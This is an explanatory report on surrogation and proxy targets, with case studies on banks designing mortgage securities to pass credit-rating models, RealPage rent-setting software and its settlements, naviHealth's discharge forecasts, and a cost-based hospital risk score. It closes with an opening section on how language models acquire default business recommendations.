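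Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for signs of this effort with brain scans. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active when participants read about measures than when they read about strategies. People who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. This fits the explanation but does not prove that longer thought prevents surrogation, because people who were better at the task or cared more about it might both think longer and surrogate less.

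A measure can also change what people believe. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that paying people based on a single measure led them to distort their decisions, and that this distortion partly explained a change in their beliefs about how strongly the measure affected the real outcome. They may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had already done. This is closer to a lasting change than anything Armstrong and Brodie observed, because someone who now believes that a survey score drives customer satisfaction might favor it in later decisions, even without a bonus.

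### What reduced surrogation

Paying managers on several measures, as Choi and colleagues did, probably helps because the measures can favor different choices. Suppose a hotel chain wants satisfied guests and can afford one of two renovations. The first would raise the survey score by 8 points and repeat bookings by 1 percent, and the second would raise them by 5 points and 6 percent. A manager who sees only the survey scores would pick the first, but one who sees both figures has to consider what the chain wants from its guests. If the two measures always moved together, the second would not give the manager a reason to consider this.

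The same researchers then tested whether giving people a say in the strategy would reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), people who chose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, the researchers found no such benefit for people who only deliberated about it. If this carries over to companies, head office cannot expect much from consulting managers about a strategy it has already settled. Letting every manager choose is also impractical, because a company usually needs its departments to follow the same strategy.

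Companies can also let managers change the measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports an experiment on product innovation that varied the flexibility of the measurement system and the pace of change in the business environment. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when conditions were changing faster and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. UNSW BusinessThink gives the example of a carmaker that measures innovation by counting new features per model. If customers start to care more about after-sale service, managers in a flexible system can add a measure of it. The researchers think flexibility works because having to ask whether a measure is still suitable reminds managers that the measure is not the strategy itself. In a real company, managers could also use this freedom to replace a measure that makes them look bad, which is a reason for someone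 else to review the changes.

Bentley tested a cheaper remedy, letting people explain their decisions in writing, and found that they distorted those decisions less and surrogated less. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two medical-device case studies in which company values helped managers keep the larger goals in view while they dealt with competing measures of cost, quality and service. Case studies cannot show how those managers would have behaved without the values, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the remedies that researchers tested in experiments.

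Some executives encourage surrogation. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that senior executives deliberately designed dashboards (screens of key figures) so that managers below them would treat the figures as the strategy. Those managers believed that well-chosen figures improved their own performance and the company's. Their opinion is weak evidence that the figures worked, since many users of portfolio planning and what-if analysis were just as satisfied. But treating the figures as the strategy is a reasonable way to run a warehouse or a call center if they cover most of what the company wants from it.

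## Credit-rating models: when banks designed products to pass the test

In the surrogation experiments, participants chose among options someone else had designed. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks that sold mortgage investments designed the options themselves, and they could test each design on the credit-rating agencies' models before the agencies graded it. Credit-rating agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to default. The largest are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

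### How risky mortgages earned a top rating

Securitization turns loans into investments that a lender can sell. A bank transfers several thousand mortgages to a legally separate company, which pays for them by selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into slices of differing risk. Suppose a $100 million pool has a top slice of $80 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a bottom slice of $5 million. Investors in the top slice get paid first, and losses fall on the bottom slice first. If the pool loses $12 million, the bottom slice loses all $5 million, the middle slice loses $7 million, and the top slice loses nothing.

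The top slice is therefore safer than the mortgages behind it, even if they are subprime loans, made to people whose credit records rule out an ordinary mortgage. MacKenzie (2011) reports in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* that about four-fifths of a typical subprime security was rated AAA, the same grade as American government bonds. The middle slices were usually rated BBB, near the bottom of what agencies call investment grade.

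Many investors could not buy securities below a certain rating, including 74 percent of American fund managers in one survey that MacKenzie cites. More than 100 federal laws referred to ratings, and banks could keep smaller reserves against highly rated investments. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a research summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how securitization got around such limits. An investor who could not buy low-rated corporate loans could buy a AAA security backed by a pool of them.

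### The riskiest pool that passes

The agencies published their models and let banks download them as software. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, a bank would put together a pool of loans and run the model. If the slices did not get the ratings it wanted, the bank swapped some of the loans and ran the model again. Two of MacKenzie's interviewees had helped automate this search, one inside a bank and the other for a commercial product.

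Riskier borrowers pay more interest, but investors accept low interest on anything rated AAA, and the bank keeps most of the difference. The bank therefore wants the pool of loans that pays the most interest and still passes the rating model's test.

In this invented example, each pool contains $100 million of mortgages, and investors as a group accept 5 percent interest. The agency gives the top $80 million a AAA rating if its model predicts that the pool would lose at most $20 million in a severe recession.

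| Pool | Interest borrowers pay | Loss the model predicts | AAA rating? | Loss in an actual severe recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 percent | $12 million | Yes | $13 million |
| B | 8 percent | $19 million | Yes | $32 million |
| C | 8.5 percent | $24 million | No | $25 million |

The bank chooses B, which leaves it 3 percent a year after paying investors, compared with 1 percent for A. Many of B's borrowers have good credit scores but insecure jobs, and the model counts only the scores. In a severe recession, the AAA investors would lose $12 million on B, compared with $5 million on C, which failed the test.

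The bank can find B without anyone there knowing about the insecure jobs, just by ranking the passing pools by the interest they pay. This tends to select pools whose risk the model underestimates, much as screening many takeovers tends to select ones whose gains are overestimated.

BBB slices used to be a check on this, because they were hard to sell and their buyers were careful. MacKenzie reports that these buyers could ask for the records of individual loans, spend up to a week reviewing them, and demand changes to the pool. Banks then began to combine BBB slices from many securities into a kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which was itself divided into slices. Most of the CDO could get a AAA rating. By 2005–06, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of the BBB slices of subprime securities. Their managers often had less than a day to look at the loans. Some complained about the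 quality, but one interviewee told MacKenzie that they had to buy something.

### Default rates a hundred times too low

S&P's model for rating CDOs needed an estimate of how many mortgage securities of each grade would default. MacKenzie compares the three-year estimates in the June 2006 version with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed to default | Actually defaulted | Ratio |
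|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008 percent | 0.10 percent | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042 percent | 8.16 percent | 194 |
| A | 0.088 percent | 29.21 percent | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488 percent | 56.10 percent | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881 percent | 66.67 percent | 76 |

Some of these securities had more than three years to default and others had less, but that difference could not produce gaps this large.

MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the assumptions were defensible in 2006, given experience up to then. When a mild recession began in 2000, late payments on subprime mortgages doubled within six months, yet most investors lost nothing, even on BBB slices. They think the assumptions became so wrong because banks used them to build securities unlike the earlier ones. If so, this is another case of counterperformativity, as portfolio insurance may have been in 1987.

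The comparison alone can't prove this, because a nationwide fall in house prices would have pushed defaults well above the assumptions even if no bank had gamed a model. The earlier experience was also partly luck, since house prices kept rising through that recession, so some borrowers in trouble could sell their homes and lenders lost less when they foreclosed. To separate the effect of gaming from that of house prices, researchers need data on individual loans.

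### What lenders stopped finding out

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied loans for first-time home purchases issued from 1997 to 2006, using a database that covered more than 90 percent of securitized subprime loans. During those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent.

Their explanation depends on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a borrower's credit score or the size of the loan relative to the home's value, is easy to document and pass on. Soft information is anything else a lender might learn that an outsider can't verify. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of a borrower's job security and upcoming large expenses.

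Suppose ten applicants have the same credit score and want the same size of loan on similar homes. Interviewing them all would cost $5,000 and identify one who would default, costing whoever holds the loan $40,000. A lender that keeps its loans should interview the applicants. If it sells the loans instead, it gets the same price for all ten, because the buyer sees only the hard information. Interviewing would then cost the lender $5,000 plus its profit on the loan it turned down. Buyers may well suspect that one borrower in ten will default and pay less for every loan, but that still gives the lender no reason to find out which one.

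Rajan and colleagues could not observe what lenders asked applicants, so they looked at interest rates. If lenders use soft information, borrowers with the same credit score should often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. Rates also became more uniform among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where soft information is most useful. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), concludes that lenders came to set rates using only the information they reported to investors.

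The researchers then built a default model similar in approach to S&P's mortgage model. They fitted it to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. It predicted that about 6 percent of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. The model's errors grew as securitization spread. From 2003 on, they were larger for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets, as one would expect if lenders had stopped asking about them. As a check, the researchers predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most subprime loans, and the average error was close to zero.

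### Did house prices do it?

Rajan and colleagues also tested how much of the error came from falling house prices. They refitted the model each year with all earlier loans, then gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan began, which no real forecaster could have known.

| Year of loan | Percentage points by which the original model was too low | After refitting | After also adding later house prices |
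|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices therefore account for about two-fifths of the remaining error for 2005 loans and three-fifths for 2006 loans. They can't explain the errors for loans issued from 2001 to 2004, because national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans began. The two causes also overlap. MacKenzie notes that cheap money from securitization helped to inflate house prices.

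Kiefer and Mayock (2020) pose a more serious challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* They tested default models on millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016 and found that both traditional statistical models and machine learning could be very inaccurate on loans from other years. The problem continued after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how borrowers' characteristics at the start of a loan relate to later events, such as losing a job or a fall in their home's value.

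So default models can fail without anyone gaming them, and a large prediction error doesn't by itself show that lenders stopped collecting soft information. The evidence on interest rates and poorly documented loans supports that claim better, because general economic instability gives lenders no obvious reason to rely more on credit scores.

### Fees, fraud and poor models

The banks that created these securities also paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business to a more generous agency. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) blames the agencies' pursuit of market share and profit. There is good evidence that at least one agency gave higher ratings than its own model supported, which would have reduced banks' need to design products around the model. Griffin and Tang found that 91.2 percent of the AAA CDO slices in their sample from before April 2007 met only the agency's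 standard for AA. Had the agency followed its model and its standards, those slices would have averaged BBB.

But fees probably do not explain everything. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) reports that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that some banks shopped around for favorable ratings. However, more than 80 percent of slices had ratings from two or three agencies. For ordinary mortgage securities, MacKenzie cites a study in which the portion rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after adjusting for loan quality. In a typical security, that would mean a fall from about 24 percent of the total to 19 percent, which is small compared with default rates a hundred times higher than expected.

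The models also had faults that had little to do with gaming. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that from 2004 to 2007 Moody's and S&P used data that could not predict how high-risk mortgages would perform. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the subcommittee in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that the agencies had failed to assess the risks of new kinds of mortgage.

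A further weakness of CDO ratings was that they depended on the agencies' estimate of the correlation between defaults. If two BBB slices each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting, the chance that both will is 1 percent if they are independent (a correlation of 0) and 10 percent if they always default together (a correlation of 1). S&P used 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, S&P had too little data for a reliable estimate and reused its figure for companies in the same industry. But each mortgage security already contained loans from all over the country, so the main remaining risk was a nationwide slump. Combining many such securities does little to reduce that risk.

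Around 2006, specialists at one agency traced the calculation back to the underlying mortgages and got a correlation of about 0.8. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that even 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB slices unprofitable. The specialists were not responsible for rating these CDOs and never wrote up their result. The agencies did trace the risk back to the original debts for CDOs made from slices of corporate CDOs, which a single department handled from start to finish. The agencies had similar reasons to please their customers in both cases, so MacKenzie thinks the division of work between departments mattered as well as fees.

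Banks could game the models only because of these faults. The gaming also raised the stakes, since a wrong correlation does much more damage once banks build hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of products that depend on it.

Fraud is also hard to separate from lost information. Tax Research UK's *Senate inquiry faults ratings agencies* (2010) reproduces a Financial Times report that Moody's and S&P had willfully ignored signs of fraud among lenders. Black (2015) quotes the economists Mian and Sufi, who cite several studies linking fraud to securitized and poorly documented mortgages. A borrower who invents an income has committed fraud, but a lender that expected to keep the loan would have had more reason to check. Rajan and colleagues looked for one trick, in which borrowers temporarily raise their credit scores to get a loan. Scores raised this way should soon drop again, but drops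 were more common among borrowers with high scores, while the model's errors were largest for those with low scores.

### From "Will they repay?" to "Will it pass?"

MacKenzie describes how lenders' reasons for making loans reversed. Until about 2000, most American lenders that sold mortgages did so to fund more lending. Bad loans would have hurt their reputation and made it harder to raise money. In the following decade, many made loans to have something to securitize, and finance companies paid brokers commissions for applications. The loan officer's job changed from judging whether the borrower would repay to judging whether the loan would pass the test.

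This is narrowing, because lenders gave less weight to the soft information that the models left out. The companies' ultimate aim may not have changed. Lenders wanted to make money in both 1997 and 2006, and a careful lender in 1997 may have cared about repayment only because it would bear the loss. The ratings let lenders make money without caring about repayment, but only because investors and regulators relied on the ratings.

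Some bankers seem to have wrongly assumed that a high rating meant a product was safe. One group of traders at Morgan Stanley doubted that American mortgages would be repaid and bet against BBB slices. They also took on the risk of the top slices of other banks' CDOs, and lost $9 billion. They would have had little reason to take that risk if they had seen the AAA rating merely as a test for sellers to pass.

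The loss of soft information was also hard to undo. In 2007, a bank that wanted to know which borrowers had insecure jobs could not find out by switching to a better model, because the loan files held credit scores and loan sizes, and often nobody had asked borrowers about their jobs.

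## Software that sets rents and predicts hospital stays

A credit-rating model grades a product, but the bank still decides what to sell. Some newer programs recommend the decision itself, such as what rent to charge for an apartment or when to send a patient home, and many organizations use the same program. These programs are the closest precedents for AI advisors.

### How RealPage recommends a rent

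RealPage, a Texas company, sells software to landlords and property managers. Two of its products, YieldStar and the newer AI Revenue Management, recommend rents for each type of apartment in a building. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, describes how they work. The software predicts how many people will apply for an apartment and how many tenants will renew their leases. It also sets a target for the number of leases, and a lower target can lead to a higher recommended rent. In the years the lawsuit covers, the software used confidential data about competing landlords' signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies.

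According to the government's complaint, the software also had a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both derived from competitors' data. Suppose the floor for an apartment is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,600. If the model calculates a best rent of $1,350 in a weak month, the software recommends $1,400. If the model calculates $1,650 in a strong month, the software can still recommend $1,650. With equal numbers of weak and strong months, the average recommendation is $1,525 instead of $1,500.

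RealPage says landlords may follow, change or ignore a recommendation, but accepting one took less effort than refusing it. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reproduces a RealPage dashboard that gave managers two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". Landlords could also switch on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main developers, told ProPublica in 2022 that leasing agents showed "way too much empathy" toward renters, and that this was one reason to move pricing decisions away from the building.

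Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that refusing the software's rents meant asking another division of her own company to review them. She and other staff did this when the software recommended steep increases and leasing slowed sharply. The landlord then raised the rents more gradually. Lott thought the staff had been right about some of the rents and might have been wrong about others.

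Former RealPage employees said landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of the software's rent recommendations. Landlords may have thought the recommendations were good, so the high rate doesn't prove that they found it hard to refuse. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, compared a manager who approved every recommendation to someone wearing a blindfold, and said the company expected staff to challenge 10 to 20 percent of them.

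### From full buildings to higher revenue

Many property managers used to lower the rent when an apartment stood empty. A hypothetical building with 100 apartments shows why this might cost the owner money.

| Monthly rent | Apartments occupied | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 98 | $147,000 |
| $1,600 | 95 | $152,000 |

At the higher rent, revenue is 3.4 percent higher even though three more apartments are empty. The other 95 households each pay $100 more.

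Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, described something close to this to investors in 2017. A company with more than 40,000 apartments had been aiming for 97 or 98 percent occupancy in markets where it was a leader. After it began using YieldStar, it operated at 95 percent and its revenue rose by 3 to 4 percent. Winn said executives had at first found it "very hard" to accept that they could earn more with emptier buildings.

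Camden Property Trust, one of the first users, had a similar experience. After it introduced YieldStar in 2006, tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points and revenue rose by 7.4 percent. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication that this showed the drawbacks of "keeping the heads in the beds above all else". When ProPublica reminded him of the remark years later, he said it sounded awful and did not reflect how the company saw its tenants.

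These accounts are the best evidence that the software changed landlords' goals, but they can also be read more modestly. The owners may have always wanted revenue and used high occupancy as a proxy for it, in which case the software only corrected a poor rule of thumb. Winn was also selling the product, so he had no reason to include landlords who lost money with it in his examples.

The change looks more like narrowing when we consider the leasing agents, who gave some weight to whether a renter could afford an increase. Roper wanted to take that out of the decision. In Seattle, Tami Drougas managed a building without pricing software because she thought such systems take "the humanity out of what we do". The building's rents had barely moved in recent years, and Drougas believed that low turnover kept its costs down. A landlord can value good relations with tenants for their own sake,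 for the money they save, or both. A program that recommends rents from predicted applications and renewals could account for some of the savings, but not for good relations as an end in themselves.

Owners could still tell the software how full they wanted their buildings to be. But if someone wanted high occupancy, a colleague could now use the software's revenue figures to show how much money it cost.

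### Better response to demand, or coordination?

If rents rise after a landlord adopts the software, it may be helping each landlord notice changes in demand sooner, or it may be leading competing landlords to charge what suits them as a group. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate these two explanations using data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. About a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments had it by 2019.

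The two explanations lead to different predictions, especially about slumps and about neighborhoods where many buildings use the same software.

| Comparison | If the software only tracks demand better | If users act as a group | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a slump | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have rents at least as high, and emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings (2008–10) |
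| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | The same | Higher rents, emptier buildings (2014–16) |
| Users in neighborhoods with more users of the same software | Rents and occupancy both rise or both fall | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

The first result is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand. In the slump after the financial crisis, landlords without it were slow to cut rents and had more empty apartments than those who used it. This result also counts against the simplest explanation of the software's effect on occupancy, which is that it merely made landlords more willing to tolerate vacancies. If that were all it did, its users would have had emptier buildings in the slump too.

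Landlords who adopted the software may have differed from others in ways that also affected their rents. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. Companies also usually decide on adoption centrally, not building by building, and a company is more likely to adopt if it operates in other cities where the software is common. Its presence in those cities should have little to do with conditions around any one building. When Calder-Wang and Kim used only the variation in adoption that came from this source, they found the same pattern over slumps and booms.

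The result for neighborhoods suggests coordination, because strong local demand would have raised both rents and occupancy. But higher operating costs could also raise both rents and vacancies. To address this, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it typically loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the professionally managed buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because renters have fewer places to go. A program that used the second figure would recommend higher rents.

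They then tested whether actual rents fit better with landlords each maximizing their own profit or with landlords maximizing their joint profit. Joint profit fit better among users of YieldStar and among users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), which was YieldStar's main rival until RealPage bought it in 2017. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. A general understanding among local landlords would hardly explain this pattern, because landlords would have had no reason to limit it to users of the same software.

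The LRO result also raises a question about how any coordination worked, because LRO depended on confidential information about competitors much less than YieldStar did. Donald Davidoff, who designed LRO, told ProPublica that he relied on public market data to avoid concerns about collusion, although the Justice Department says that users could enter confidential information by hand and sometimes did. Pooled confidential data may therefore not be the whole explanation for either group.

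Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of an apartment in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million apartments they count is about $1.3 billion. Slides they presented later the same month give $53 a month. The two monthly figures are about 2 and 4 percent of the average rent in the ten cities, $1,431. In December 2024, White House economists estimated $70 a month and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Because these estimates differ so much, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

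The direction is not settled either. An article on PYMNTS presents Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol's argument that a landlord acting alone may have good reason to leave an apartment empty for a while. Suppose a landlord can sign a tenant today for $1,500 a month, or wait a month for an even chance of $1,800 and otherwise get $1,500. Over the next 12 months, signing today brings in $18,000 and waiting brings in $18,150 on average. Software that is good at judging such chances would recommend more vacancies even if landlords did not coordinate.

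Pooled data could also change rents by giving every landlord a better idea of demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish this effect from collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. In the earlier study, Calder-Wang and Kim say that they never saw the algorithm and did not detect any act of coordination. Their data also end before the pandemic and before RealPage introduced AI Revenue Management.

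### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. It accused the property managers of sharing confidential data and agreeing to use software that aligned their rents, and accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software.

RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved it. Fortune (2025) notes that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. Several of the terms deal with the features that made recommendations high or hard to refuse:

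- When it recommends a rent, the software may generally use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- If the software can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage, and the landlord must choose that percentage.
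- RealPage may not artificially reduce the target number of leases.
- RealPage may not prevent landlords from overriding a recommendation or reward them for accepting one, and each landlord must set its own rules for automatic acceptance.

A monitor will check compliance for at least three years. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a research and advocacy group, asked the department to explain how these terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. Removing competitors' data may not prevent that, because landlords who apply the same rule to their own data may still react to a change in demand in the same way.

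RealPage told ProPublica that its software gives priority to a building's own supply and demand, lowers rents when demand falls, and carries less risk of collusion than the older practice of phoning competitors to ask their rents. Calder-Wang and Kim's results for the slump support the claim that it lowers rents when demand falls. After the settlement, a lawyer for RealPage denied any wrongdoing and said the government had agreed to "bless the legality" of the company's past and planned changes to its products.

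Renters had brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October. *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group), the official claims website, gives the total as $359,925,000 and says the settling companies deny all the allegations. Neither the federal settlement nor the renters' settlements required a court to decide whether anyone had fixed rents.

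Some of the landlords have settled separately. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, paid several states $7 million, and the Justice Department's July *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) covers a settlement with another manager, Willow Bridge. State cases continued after RealPage's federal settlement, and WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina was still pursuing its own. RealPage argues that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument. In the Tennessee litigation, a judge ruled that four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but could not bring claims on behalf of residents already covered by the renters' settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter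 Deals*.

In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban software that coordinates rents between landlords. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech. California also passed a broader law that October, which covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry and forbids pressuring a business into adopting an algorithm's recommended price.

### A forecast of when patients should go home

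After leaving the hospital, many older Americans spend some weeks recovering in a nursing home. If they have a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the public insurance program for older people, the insurer decides how long it will pay. Several insurers left much of this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020.

naviHealth used a program called nH Predict. It compared a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with those of patients in a database of about six million. From the most similar cases, it estimated how long the patient would need to stay and produced a target date for discharge.

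Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated the program in 2023. They described one patient, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although her records showed she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the bathroom alone. A judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further treatment.

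In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth had turned the estimate into a performance target. According to internal documents and former employees, managers told staff in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and in 2023 tightened this to 1 percent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, one patient who needed an extra week would use up the allowance for about 40 such stays.

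A forecast can be right on average and still be a bad target. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 16, 20 and 27 days of care. The average is 17, so a forecast of 17 days for each is as good as the data allow. If the insurer stops paying after 17 days, the fourth patient loses 3 days of necessary care and the fifth loses 10. Enforcing the forecast also makes it look more accurate than it is, because the longer stays are cut to 17 days.

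If the reporting is correct, the target changed what the staff were trying to do. They were supposed to judge whether a patient was ready to go home, and now they also had to make the discharge date match the forecast. It is less clear whether the target changed the company's aim. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed amount for each member, so they save money when stays are shorter, with or without a forecast. The program may only have given managers an exact number to use in pursuing savings they already wanted.

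UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. It said the prediction is a guide that helps staff tell families and caregivers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, because a doctor may sign every refusal while the employee who prepares the case is under pressure to meet the predicted date.

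On the day of STAT's second report, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that only about 0.2 percent of members appealed refusals, and that those who did won more than 90 percent of the time. If these figures are right, many refusals were probably wrong, but patients with the strongest cases are likely to be the ones who appeal, so the error rate for all refusals could be much lower than 90 percent. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Members of Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, brought a similar case in Kentucky.

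The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2024, based on insurers' own records, that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures cover requests to begin care, whereas nH Predict estimated how long care should last. The pandemic also disrupted the normal approval process in 2020. The increase is consistent with the company becoming stricter, but it does not show what the forecast contributed.

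### Cost in place of need

The naviHealth staff knew which number they had to match, but hospitals can also adopt a different aim without noticing if a program's supplier has chosen a proxy for them. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They find these patients with commercial software that gives each person a risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used programs at a large teaching hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically considered patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and referred those in the top 45 percent to their doctors to decide.

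The program predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year. It did this well, and equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a white patient. At the threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

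The researchers calculated that the share of Black patients among those automatically considered would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if the hospital gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white patients until the two groups at the threshold were equally ill.

They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients in the top 3 percent |
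|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0 percent |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7 percent |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although the hospital would have described all three models as finding high-risk patients. The researchers contacted the company that made the program, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The company and the researchers then worked on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84 percent, measured by the number of extra chronic illnesses Black patients had at the same score.

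Cost can be a sensible target, since sicker patients usually cost more and a hospital that mainly wants to save money might choose it deliberately. But it doesn't match the aim of a hospital that wants to help the patients in greatest need. The study shows narrowing in the program's decisions, which gave too little weight to need, but it doesn't show that anyone at the hospital had come to care less about need.

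### What it would take to reverse the change

Retraining the hospital program on a better target removed most of the bias, and its users didn't have to change their minds or even know about the retraining. Retraining nH Predict would have achieved much less. A perfect forecast of the average stay would still be too short for many patients, so naviHealth's managers would have had to drop the 1 percent target, which they could have done without changing the software.

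The change among landlords may be the hardest to reverse. The settlement protects their right to refuse a recommendation, but that matters only to those who want to refuse. The executives in Winn's example had learned that buildings at 95 percent occupancy earn more than full ones, and they could keep using that knowledge after canceling their subscription. Of the three cases, this comes closest to a tool making a lasting change to an organization's purpose. It also has the weakest evidence, since the main source is a chief executive promoting his product to investors, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could directly measure the effect of a different target.

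## What language models recommend to managers by default

The supplier of the hospital program chose cost as its target, so Obermeyer and colleagues could test the effect of choosing a different one. A language model, a program that learns from text and writes answers to requests, has no such target for its business advice, but its advice can still favor one option. An AI advisor's default recommendation is what it recommends when the request doesn't favor either option, as when a manager asks whether a company should compete on price or quality without hinting at a preference. If a model nearly always recommends quality in such cases, it may steer companies toward quality whether or not it suits them.

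### Where a lean can come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Suppose 70 of every 100 articles about companies in a certain position recommend a distinctive product and the other 30 recommend low prices. A model that reproduced this mix would recommend the distinctive product 70 percent of the time, but one that always gave its most probable answer would recommend it every time. Advice that is only moderately more common in the text can therefore become the only advice the model gives.

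The developer then trains the model to be helpful and avoid doing harm, which is known as alignment training. This usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request and becomes more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Some methods also penalize the model for moving too far from how it answered before this stage.

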